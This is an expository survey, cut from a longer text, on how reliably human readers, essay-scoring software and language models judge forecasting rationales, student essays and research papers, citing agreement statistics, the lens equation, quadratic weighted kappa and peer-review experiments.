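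The *Appendix* to the organisers' account of that season illustrates the process with a question about whether anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over part of Syria. A forecaster who put the chance at 15% wrote a long tip with numbered lists of military, economic and political obstacles, including a cost of about $1 billion a month and the lack of a UN mandate. One reader gave it a 4 and cut her own forecast from 30% to 15%. No such announcement was made, so the revision improved her Brier score from 0.09 to about 0.02.

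### How well the ratings tracked accuracy

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues analysed the tips on yes-or-no questions that had at least ten words and three ratings. This left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales on 87 questions. These rationales averaged 133 words, compared with 60 in the main sample, probably in part because writers chose which comments to put forward. The accompanying forecasts were no more accurate than usual.

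Readers' average rating of a rationale correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast. By the previous section's rough conversion, the higher-rated of two forecasts would be the more accurate one about 52% of the time. The composite of GPT-4o's scores for reasoning patterns (EQMs) correlated at 0.23 on the same forecasts, but GPT-4o, unlike the readers, had seen the probabilities.

Readers did much better at the forecaster level. Among the 141 people with at least ten rated rationales, the average rating correlated at 0.40 with accuracy over the season, compared with 0.50 for the EQM composite. With so few people, the gap between 0.40 and 0.50 could be chance. It is wider and clearer among the 409 people with at least one rated rationale, at 0.26 against 0.42. (The *Appendix* reports a correlation of similar size, 0.27, between forecasters' accuracy and the usefulness of their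 tips.)

Like the EQM composite, the ratings were mainly useful for identifying weak forecasts. Forecasts in the lowest ninth by rating were 0.10 less accurate than the crowd median, and those in the third-lowest ninth were 0.05 less accurate. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy within the middle third or within the top third.

Readers also disagreed with each other a lot. Among pairs of readers who had rated at least a hundred of the same rationales, the ratings correlated at 0.33 on average, with a kappa of 0.24. When the researchers reduced the scale to above 3 or not, pairs agreed 68.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement.

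For comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 82% of the time (kappa 0.56) on whether a pattern was present in a rationale. But the models were checking for sixty fairly specific patterns, some of which almost never appear, while the readers were judging each rationale overall. So the figures don't show that two models would agree more than two people on how good a rationale is.

Disagreement among readers is not the main reason the correlation between ratings and accuracy is only 0.07, because each rationale had about eleven ratings on average and averaging cancels much of the individual variation. If two typical readers' ratings correlate at 0.33, the standard formula for averaged ratings gives the average of eleven a reliability of roughly 0.85. Averaging the ratings of an unlimited number of similar readers would then raise the correlation with accuracy only to about 0.08. The rating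 of a single reader, such as a manager reading a rationale alone, would have a correlation of about 0.04.

### Length and confidence

Readers' ratings of rationales are much easier to predict than the accuracy of forecasts. A model that used the EQM scores and the length of each rationale predicted average ratings with a correlation of 0.74. Most of its predictive power came from two features. "Fact Based", the pattern for rationales that rely on verifiable facts, correlated with ratings at 0.64, and the square root of word count correlated at 0.62. Length was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the same forecasts (-0.03).

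The readers mostly rewarded features that tend to accompany accurate forecasts, such as concrete reasoning and attention to timing, and penalized those that tend to accompany less accurate ones, such as vagueness, gut feeling and oversimplification. Across all the features, a feature's correlation with ratings correlated at 0.45 with its correlation with accuracy.

The larger problem was how much weight readers gave to each feature. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues used the same features in two regressions, one predicting ratings and the other accuracy. Length had the largest weight in the ratings regression but a small negative weight in the accuracy regression. "Extreme confidence" was the strongest predictor of inaccuracy but had almost no weight in the ratings regression. The two sets of weights correlated at only 0.06. This probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the accuracy weights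 were estimated from noisy outcomes and fifty overlapping features, and noise in the weights pulls the correlation towards zero.

The comparison on extreme confidence is also a little unfair to the readers, because only GPT-4o saw the numerical forecasts. Readers could notice when a writer said that something "will not" happen, but not when a mild paragraph came with a forecast of 99%. Some of their apparent neglect of overconfidence may therefore come from hiding the number.

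Rewarding length was also reasonable. A longer tip usually contains more information, which someone rating usefulness would want. Better forecasters also tend to write more, even though length is almost useless for judging single forecasts. A reader who rewards length will therefore be better at picking out good forecasters than good forecasts, which could explain part of the gap between 0.40 and 0.07.

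Length becomes a bigger problem when writers have a reason to want high ratings. In the same season, the organisers told some forecasters they would be judged on their process, partly through readers' ratings, and told others that only accuracy would count. According to the *Appendix*, readers rated the process group's tips 0.17 points more useful than the accuracy group's on the five-point scale. The difference fell to 0.01 after adjustment for the length of the tips and the number of checklist concepts that writers reported using. Readers didn't see which concepts the writers had ticked. The process group's forecasts were less accurate than the accuracy group's.

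The group with an incentive to please readers wrote more and got better marks but forecast worse, which is a fairly direct warning about using readers' marks as a target. But the marks were only part of the process score, which also included measures of how people went about forecasting, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss of accuracy came from trying to please readers.

### The lens equation with these numbers

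The lens equation gives a rough idea of how much better the readers could have done. Achievement was 0.07. The EQM composite gives a predictability of 0.23, and the model of the readers' ratings gives a consistency of 0.74. If $C$, the term for anything useful that the listed cues miss, is zero, then

$$0.07 = G \times 0.23 \times 0.74, \qquad G \approx 0.41$$

The implied matching is about 0.41, below the average of 0.71 that Karelaia and Hogarth found in tasks with more than three cues. If the readers had weighted the cues perfectly but applied the weights no more consistently, their success would have been 0.23 × 0.74, or about 0.17. With perfect consistency as well, it would have been 0.23. On these assumptions, perfect weighting alone would more than double the readers' success but still leave it low.

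One of the assumptions can be checked against the study's correlation between the EQM composite and the ratings, which was 0.17. If the part of the ratings that the cues don't explain is unrelated to the composite, this correlation equals matching times consistency, so matching is 0.17/0.74, or about 0.23 rather than 0.41. The listed cues would then account for only about 0.04 of the 0.07. The other 0.03 would have to come from things the readers noticed but the patterns didn't cover, such as a factual error or a good argument that fits no pattern. But with only 87 questions, an amount this small could easily be noise.

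The assumption about predictability matters more. The 0.23 comes from a model that used the probability, whereas the readers had only the text. If the text alone predicted accuracy at 0.10, the same achievement of 0.07 would imply a matching of 0.95, meaning that the readers used the available cues almost as well as anyone could. Nobody has measured the text-only figure for EQMs, so we can't tell from the calculation whether the readers weighted the cues badly or had few useful cues. The regression weights for length are better evidence of bad weighting, because the readers could see how long each rationale was.

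The equation is exact when both models are linear regressions on the same cues and the same rationales. The analysis here departs from this in two smaller ways, because the weights for accuracy came from the first three seasons and the model of the ratings included length as an extra cue. The ratings are also averages over several readers, so 0.74 describes the consistency of the group, and a typical individual would be less consistent.

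### A later experiment with the opposite result

The data on questions that resolved in the summer of 2025 came from Team Dynamics, an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants wrote their own rationales, then rated other people's from 1 to 5 by how helpful each was for updating their forecasts.

The table compares the results with those from ACE. The last column, calculated from the correlations in the paper, shows how strongly the best linear combination of ratings and EQMs would correlate with accuracy.

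| | Readers' ratings | EQM composite | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACE, single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Team Dynamics, single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| ACE, forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Team Dynamics, forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

For single forecasts in ACE, the readers' ratings added nothing to the EQM composite. In Team Dynamics, the ratings did slightly better than the composite, and combining the two raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.22, so the readers must have responded to something relevant that the composite missed. Their ratings also distinguished between forecasts across the whole range, while the composite was again mostly useful at the bottom.

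The readers' tastes had not changed much. A model that Karvetski, Huang and colleagues fitted to the ACE ratings predicted the Team Dynamics ratings at 0.54, and the square root of word count was again among the best predictors, at 0.53. Readers can evidently be strongly influenced by length and still pick up some information about accuracy. Length itself may also have been a better sign of accuracy on these questions, but the paper doesn't report that correlation.

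The two settings differed in several ways that could explain the change. The Team Dynamics readers judged helpfulness without a checklist, so a tip couldn't gain marks just by applying approved methods. Readers' ratings also needed no weights, whereas the EQM weights came from ACE, which may have put the composite at a disadvantage on new questions about quantities.

Whether the readers saw the forecasts may matter even more. The ACE readers did not, but Karvetski, Huang and colleagues don't say whether the Team Dynamics readers did. If they did, they could have given lower ratings to rationales with implausible forecasts, and their ratings would be much more comparable to GPT-4o's scores. If they didn't, they might still have been able to guess the forecast from the rationale. Someone predicting a price or a rate often states its current value and the change they expect, which reveals more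 about the forecast than a paragraph about why talks are unlikely to resume.

Readers who can tell roughly what the forecast is may also give higher ratings to rationales that agree with their own views. That would be a poor way to judge reasoning, but it could predict accuracy well, because a forecast close to what most people expect is usually not far wrong. The published correlations can't distinguish this from an ability to recognise good arguments.

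The advantage over EQMs on single forecasts is small, and another set of 24 questions might reverse it, despite the reported p-value below 0.001. But the jump from 0.07 to 0.19 is too large for the ACE figure to represent human readers in general. The forecaster-level result is more consistent, since the EQM composite came out ahead in both datasets.

### Tips that readers liked and tips that helped them

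Readers rated usefulness on both scales, and a tip can be useful even if its writer made a bad forecast, because a reader might use a fact from it to make a better one. The fairer test is therefore whether highly rated tips improved readers' own forecasts. *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) reports this test on tips from the ACE tournament.

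They gave each tip three scores. The first was its average rating. The second, influence, was how often readers changed their forecasts after reading the tip. The third, benefit, was how often those changes made the readers more accurate. They had ratings and influence scores for 8,498 tips, and benefit scores for the 4,317 that led to at least one change.

Ratings correlated at 0.45 with influence but at only 0.01 with benefit. Readers were more likely to act on tips they rated highly, but when they did, those tips were no more likely to help them than poorly rated ones. Influence correlated with benefit at only 0.06.

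Still, across that whole season, about 85% of the changes that readers made after reading tips improved their accuracy. If a highly rated tip leads more readers to change their forecasts, and most changes help, then it does more good in total than a tip that everyone ignores. The correlation of 0.01 covers only readers who decided to change their forecasts.

The benefit score is also very noisy. Many tips had led to only one change, so their score was either 0 or 1, and a tiny improvement counted the same as a large one. This noise would hide a modest relationship between ratings and benefit. For this reason, when Schwartz and colleagues tested whether a model could predict benefit from the text, they used 500 tips that had each led to more than three changes. The model's predictions correlated at 0.21 with benefit, so the score was not pure noise. Length alone correlated at only 0.02 with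 benefit on the same task, although it correlated at 0.59 with ratings and 0.24 with influence.

The wording associated with high ratings differed from the wording associated with improved forecasts. After adjusting for length, Schwartz and colleagues found that readers preferred tips with numbers, quotations, parentheses and references to news articles. Tips about oil prices and production got higher ratings than their influence would suggest. Dates were more typical of tips that changed readers' forecasts than of tips that improved them.

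Words such as "no" and "unlikely" were typical of the tips that helped. This may only be because most of the events didn't happen, so a push towards "no" usually helped. The same may be true of the phrases that Zong and colleagues found in the work of good forecasters.

Helpful tips also contained more adverbs and more subordinating conjunctions, such as "though", "since" and "whereas". Writers often use "though" and "whereas" to contrast considerations, so this finding fits the earlier evidence that good forecasters acknowledge conflicting arguments. However, other parts of speech were more closely associated with high ratings than these conjunctions were.

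## Essay marking: agreement between markers and what marks measure

Readers' ratings in the ACE tournament correlated at 0.33, about the same as in a 1961 study of essay marking, where the median correlation between two readers was 0.31. Testing organisations have since found ways to make markers agree better, and computer programs can match human marks fairly well on some kinds of essay. But a program can match human marks by reproducing the markers' habits, such as a preference for longer essays, and an essay has no later outcome that would show which marker was right.

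### Fifty-three readers and 300 papers

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, a study from the US testing organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS), Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 readers. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They had nine grades to choose from and no common standard for using them. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven.

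This spread is roughly what a correlation of 0.31 implies, though it sounds worse. With 53 readers, a few will grade almost any paper far from the average. If the grades had an overall standard deviation of about two points, the highest and lowest grades for a typical paper would be about seven points apart.

More than half of the variation in grades was random or came from the preferences of individual readers. The rest included substantial agreement on general merit and five "schools of thought", each giving most weight to a different quality: ideas, organisation, mechanics such as spelling and punctuation, wording, or personal style. The readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, perhaps because the English teachers were more consistent.

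There may not be exactly five groups. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) also found considerable general agreement among 20 readers of 38 essays, but only three weak groups, which they thought might be due to chance.

### Rubrics, training and second markers

Testing organisations improved agreement largely by limiting what markers could disagree about. A rubric describes what an essay must do to earn each mark. In training, markers practise on essays that already have agreed marks and discuss where their own marks differ. For important tests, organisations also typically use more than one marker for each essay and resolve large discrepancies. ETS attributes this practice to the known limitations of human scoring.

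In a 2001 ETS experiment, human markers scored essays from 1 to 6 and were within one point of each other on 92% of them. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier researchers found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers on compulsory units in British psychology degrees. These correlations are much higher than 0.31, but the essays and markers also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to rubrics and training. A rubric can also raise agreement just by directing markers to the same easily spotted features.

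### Quadratic weighted kappa

Agreement within one point is a lenient test when most essays get a 3 or a 4. Researchers therefore usually report quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement they observe with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that get mark $i$ from one marker and $j$ from the other. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected by chance, given how often each marker uses each mark. Suppose two markers grade 100 essays on a scale from 1 to 3. The table gives the observed counts, with the counts expected by chance in brackets.

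| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A gives 1 | 10 (4) | 10 (12) | 0 (4) |
| A gives 2 | 10 (12) | 40 (36) | 10 (12) |
| A gives 3 | 0 (4) | 10 (12) | 10 (4) |

The markers differ by one point on 40 essays and agree on the rest, so the observed disagreement is 40. By chance, they would differ by one point on 48 essays and by two points on 8. Each two-point gap counts four times, so the expected disagreement is 48 + 4 × 8 = 80. Kappa is therefore 1 − 40/80 = 0.5, even though the markers never differ by more than one point.

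The squared weights can also make kappa fall when exact agreement rises. If the markers agreed exactly on 65 essays instead of 60, but differed by two points on 5 and by one point on 30, the observed disagreement would be 50. With the same chance counts, kappa would drop to about 0.38.

Quadratic weighted kappa equals the ordinary correlation when two markers' scores have the same average and spread, as they do here. Otherwise, if the correlation is positive, kappa is lower. A marker who ranks essays perfectly but is too harsh, or who bunches marks in the middle, will therefore have a kappa below the correlation.

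### Averaging several markers

Where individual markers disagree, an examiner can average several of them. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ markers whose marks correlate at $r$:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.31$ and five readers, this is 1.55/2.24, or about 0.69. That is the correlation we would expect between the average marks of two separate panels of five marking the same essays. With all 53 of Diederich's readers, the correlation would be 0.96.

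The formula treats everything the readers share as signal. Suppose they share both an eye for quality and a liking for length beyond anything it contributes to quality. If quality accounts for 0.21 of the 0.31 correlation and the liking for length for the other 0.10, the marks would have these correlations:

| | With quality | With excess length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reader | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Average of five | 0.68 | 0.47 |
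| Average of an unlimited number | 0.82 | 0.57 |

Averaging several readers' marks removes their individual quirks, so the average correlates more strongly with both quality and length. With enough readers the average would be perfectly reliable, but its correlation with quality would never rise above 0.82.

### Matching human marks without reading

A computer can easily copy a preference for length. The first automated essay scorer, Project Essay Grade, dates from 1966. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program predicted human marks from surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. ETS's e-rater uses more elaborate features but still combines them in a linear regression.

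These features are proxies. People with a good vocabulary tend to use rarer words, so a program can estimate vocabulary by counting rare words, without checking whether the writer has used them properly. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares this to judging how well-read people are by their bookshelves, which works reasonably well until people start buying books for show.

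Developers' main evidence that essay-scoring programs worked was that the programs' marks matched human marks. Time reported on a University of Akron study in which software and human readers gave roughly the same ratings to some 22,000 school essays. But Perelman had got e-rater's highest score for an essay that blamed high tuition fees on teaching assistants with private jets and starring roles in films.

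In *Stumping E-Rater*, ETS's 2001 test of e-rater against deliberate tricks, Powers, Burstein and colleagues asked experts in writing, language technology and related fields to write essays that would get higher or lower marks than they deserved. Raising a mark was easier than lowering one, and repeating the same paragraphs over and over was enough to raise it. According to an annotated bibliography from NCTE, the American association of English teachers, e-rater came within one point of the human markers on only 65% of the essays, while the humans came within one point of each other on 92%. ETS later added flags that send repetitive essays straight to human markers (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014).

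In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces a long, meaningless essay that looks grammatical. One question it generated was "Why is holiday so boisterous to gluttony?" Perelman submitted 38 of its essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, and 16 received the top mark of 6. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit.

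ETS's reply confirmed the problem on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A newer version gave somewhat lower marks, but they were still far too high. They then trained a classifier on e-rater's own features to recognise BABEL essays. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays, and it flagged fewer than a hundred of about 435,000 essays from real exams. Human markers had given nearly all of the flagged exam essays the lowest mark or none.

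Perelman objects that the detector solves a problem nobody had, because no student can run the generator in an exam. Students can pad their essays and memorise long words, but the detector would probably not flag those essays, because generated and real essays didn't overlap at all on e-rater's measure of rare vocabulary. A classifier can separate the two groups by that measure without assessing whether an essay has an argument.

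It is less clear how much students gain from milder versions of the trick. Cahill and colleagues cite an earlier ETS study in which replacing up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms left 80% to 90% of the marks unchanged. Perelman notes that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. On high-stakes tests, a human also marks the essay, and ETS typically discards a machine mark that is far from the human's. This limits the damage as long as ETS keeps using human markers.

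### Language models as markers

A current language model would probably recognise a BABEL essay as nonsense. That doesn't mean it will mark ordinary essays well.

Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of language models as essay markers, published up to August 2025. Quadratic weighted kappas between models and humans ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many fell below 0.70, the level that ETS researchers prefer for automated scoring. Within one study, kappas ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, prompt and essays. Li and colleagues didn't calculate an average, because some studies reported only their best result. Most of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, which are now old models.

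Models tended to agree with human markers more on public collections of standard test essays than on ordinary coursework. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 67 Italian essays from a psychology course and found low, statistically non-significant agreement with human marks. The models were also inconsistent when they marked the same essays again.

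In a larger and more recent test, Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Repeating the marking now gave nearly identical results, but agreement with human marks still varied a lot. The best kappa, whether from one model or a combination, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan.

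All three models bunched their marks towards the middle. On average, they marked assignments with human marks below 50 about 12 points higher than the human markers did, and those with human marks of 70 or above about 12 points lower. Some of this gap would also appear with a second human marker. If two people's marks have the same spread and correlate at 0.6, an essay that one puts 15 points above average will get, on average, only 9 points above average from the other. But this can't explain all of the bunching, because the standard deviation of the models' marks was 46% to 83% of the human one. At a correlation of 0.6, removing all the random error from human marks would reduce their spread only to about 77%.

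Combining the models didn't reliably beat using the best one alone. After adjustment for the human mark, the models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.78, which Corsi and colleagues take as evidence that the models share their mistakes. This would be the same problem of shared bias, among models instead of readers. However, "error" here means any difference from a single human mark. If all three models mark an essay down for a weakness the human marker missed, that also counts as a shared error. The bunching is better evidence of a common fault.

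Rubrics also seem to help models less than they help people. The full rubric didn't improve any of the three models' accuracy, and it made Gemini's clearly worse. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested older open-weight models and found that a full rubric improved agreement on a single overall mark. When the models had to mark several qualities separately, a bare list of those qualities usually worked better than the full rubric.

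### Argument or prose

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, such as its length, vocabulary and sentence structure. These features and the university together explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks, but only 11% of the variation in human marks. Human marks contain more random error, which no feature can explain, but even if half their variation were random, the features and university would explain only about 22% of the rest. Sentence complexity predicted the models' marks but had no detectable relationship with the human marks.

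Human markers also responded to surface features. In the same data, a combined measure of length and information density was the strongest predictor of both the human marks and the models' averaged marks. Kucia and colleagues found that their models were often much harsher than people on grammar and conventions such as punctuation.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of style more directly. A Llama and a Qwen model gave lower marks to essays with informal or non-native phrasing, but such phrasing had little effect on their marks for mathematics and programming answers. One explanation is that a model can check an equation however the student describes the steps. The mathematics result only weakly supports this, though, because the models' mathematics marks had essentially no correlation with the human marks.

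These findings suggest that models respond to prose in ways that human markers don't, but provide much less evidence about how well models judge arguments. A more direct test would be to introduce flaws into the reasoning of good essays, keep the style and length the same, and measure how far the marks fall.

### No outcome to check against

An essay mark can usually be checked only against other people's marks, whereas a forecast can be scored once the outcome is known. When a model and a human disagree about an essay, there may be no way to tell which is wrong. It also isn't obvious what the marks measure. Huddleston (1952) concluded in *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level* that measurable "ability to write" was no more than verbal ability.

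Researchers can check marks against evidence from outside the test. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) compared machine and human marks with other indicators of writing skill, including samples of students' coursework. This is a better check than whether the machine agrees with the examiner, but someone also has to judge the coursework, and that person may favour long essays too.

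Meaningless essays are unusual in that everyone knows roughly what mark they deserve, so they can expose a bad marker. But a marker that rejects them may still be unable to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one.

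## Peer review and the judging of research

Journals, conferences and funders usually ask other experts to read and rate research before accepting it. In this process, called peer review, the paper or proposal serves as a long rationale. Reviewers agree with each other about as poorly as the essay readers of 1961 did. But research allows some checks that essays don't. An editor can plant errors in a manuscript, other scientists can repeat an experiment, and citations build up over the years. By these checks, reviewers miss most planted errors, but they seem better at spotting weak work than at ranking good work.

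### How far reviewers agree

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies of journal review covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation, which measures how closely reviewers' ratings of the same manuscript agree, was 0.34, and the mean kappa was 0.17. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three reviewers' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.6.

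Agreement on grant proposals is often lower. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19 in the sciences, 0.21 in the humanities and social sciences, and about 0.23 in medical research. But *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a large European fellowship scheme, found high agreement even before the reviewers met, and suggests that this may partly reflect the high quality of the proposals. If nearly every proposal gets a high score, reviewers' scores will be close together even if they can't tell which proposals are best.

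Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. An application's result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers had to make the hard distinction between good and very good. Agreement would probably be higher across a full set of submissions.

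Reviewers disagreed partly about how to use the scale. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) explains that each reviewer was internally consistent, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses. Two reviewers could therefore write similar criticisms and give different marks.

Discussion makes reviewers agree more with others on their panel, but not with reviewers on other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), two of the researchers on the NIH project, measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers' scores. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and -0.05 between panels, so a different panel would have reached a different consensus. A funder that looked only at one panel's final scores would think its process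 was fairly reliable.

Reviewer disagreement is hard to reduce by choosing reviewers differently. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They tested reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, among other factors. Several were associated with agreement, but most effects were small.

### Two committees for the same paper

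The machine learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested its decisions by giving about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe the 2014 experiment, which they ran as programme chairs. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the 2021 experiment, when the conference had more than five times as many submissions. The organisers didn't tell reviewers about this second experiment, but authors whose papers were duplicated knew, because they had to answer two sets of reviews.

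| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review some of the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only 0.31 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021. If NeurIPS had repeated the process with new committees, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

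The 2021 disagreement rate is also slightly low because it counts as agreements 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Both committees would probably have rejected most of those papers, but without them the rate is 26.6%. On the other hand, many decisions were close. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted a borderline acceptance paired with a rejection, or a borderline rejection paired with an ordinary acceptance, as agreement, the rate fell to 16.0%.

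The committees agreed least about which papers were best. Across all the pairs, one committee picked 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three. Random picks would have overlapped on about one. These picks may be more subjective than quality scores because they also depend on which papers will interest a broad audience, but readers can still infer much less from a "best paper" label than it seems.

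Grant reviewers show a similar pattern. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* applied a hypothetical funding threshold to reviewers' scores. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top ones. This is partly because of where the threshold falls. The unfundable scores covered a much wider range, so two reviewers' scores could differ widely and still both be unfundable. The gaps between their scores were larger for the poorer applications.

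### What the committees shared

To see where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$, $f_i$ is the part that all reviewers of the paper share, $b_j$ is how generous or harsh the reviewer generally is, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28 for the shared part, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for particular opinion. So even after correcting for harshness, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

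These estimates imply a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as consistent with the 0.55 they observed between committees. But a committee's score is an average over at least three reviewers, and averages of three should correlate at about 0.75. In their own simulation, three-reviewer committees agreed on about 63% of the accepted papers, which is also higher than the roughly 50% observed.

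Cortes and Lawrence note that this gap in acceptances is within the margin of error. The gap between 0.75 and 0.55 is harder to attribute to chance, because the standard error of the correlation is only 0.065. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, as members of grant panels do, so some of the "shared" part was shared only within that committee. A correlation of 0.55 implies a reliability of about 0.29 for a single reviewer, close to the 0.34 for journals.

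The 2021 results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. The correlation between the two committees barely rose, from 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews to 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the papers.

Carelessness probably explains some of the inconsistency, but it can't explain all of it. In a 2021 survey, co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time, even though they presumably knew the papers well.

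Cortes and Lawrence also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. If reviewers must make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary. Otherwise every committee would reject the same kind of good paper, and its authors would have nowhere to publish it.

### Errors that reviewers miss

None of this shows whether reviewers are right. The cleanest test is to put known errors into a manuscript and count how many each reviewer reports. Whether a trial's randomisation contains an error is a matter of fact, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

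Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who reviews the reviewers?*, sent all the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 people who replied found about a third of the major errors, and 68% didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. Reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, compared with 17% for the few who recommended acceptance.

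The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, got similar results from its own reviewers. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, introduced eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had already accepted. The 221 reviewers commented on an average of two. Knowing who the authors were or having to sign their reports made no clear difference.

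Training improved reviewers' ability to detect errors only slightly. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. They sent everyone three papers, each with nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, before any training, and 2.71 and 3.0 in the next two.

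If three reviewers each found 29% of the errors independently, together they would find 64%. The real figure is likely to be lower because some errors are easier to see than others. Reviewers found biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three *BMJ* papers, so a second reviewer would often have found the same error as the first.

These experiments also measure only how many planted errors reviewers find, while an editor needs to know how often they raise false alarms as well. A reviewer who objects to every paragraph will find most of the planted errors and score well. Some reviewers may also have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, which would lower their scores.

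Missed errors can also explain some of the disagreement between reviewers. If two reviewers each find three of a paper's nine flaws, but not the same three, they may well reach different verdicts even if they share the same standards.

### Longer reviews get better marks

Editors who want better reviews could have the reviews scored, but those scores can reward length. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this at NeurIPS 2022 (*Peer reviews of peer reviews*, 2023). They made real reviews much longer without adding new information, then had some participants rate the originals and others rate the padded versions. The padded reviews scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

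This experiment is stronger evidence about length than the ratings of forecasting tips in the ACE tournament, because the researchers changed the length of the reviews and kept the useful content the same. The longer reviews therefore did not deserve their higher marks. A conference that rewarded reviewers based on these marks would encourage them to pad their reviews.

Goldberg and colleagues found that authors gave higher marks to reviews that recommended accepting their own papers, even after adjustment for review quality and length. Two people rating the same review disagreed 28% to 32% of the time, about as often as paper reviewers do. Reviewing the reviews adds the same kinds of noise and bias.

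### Predicting whether a finding will hold up

A reviewer can find no errors in a paper and still doubt the result. Replication, in which other scientists repeat a study, gives some evidence about whether the doubt was justified. This evidence is imperfect because a new sample can fail to show a true effect or, by chance, show a false one.

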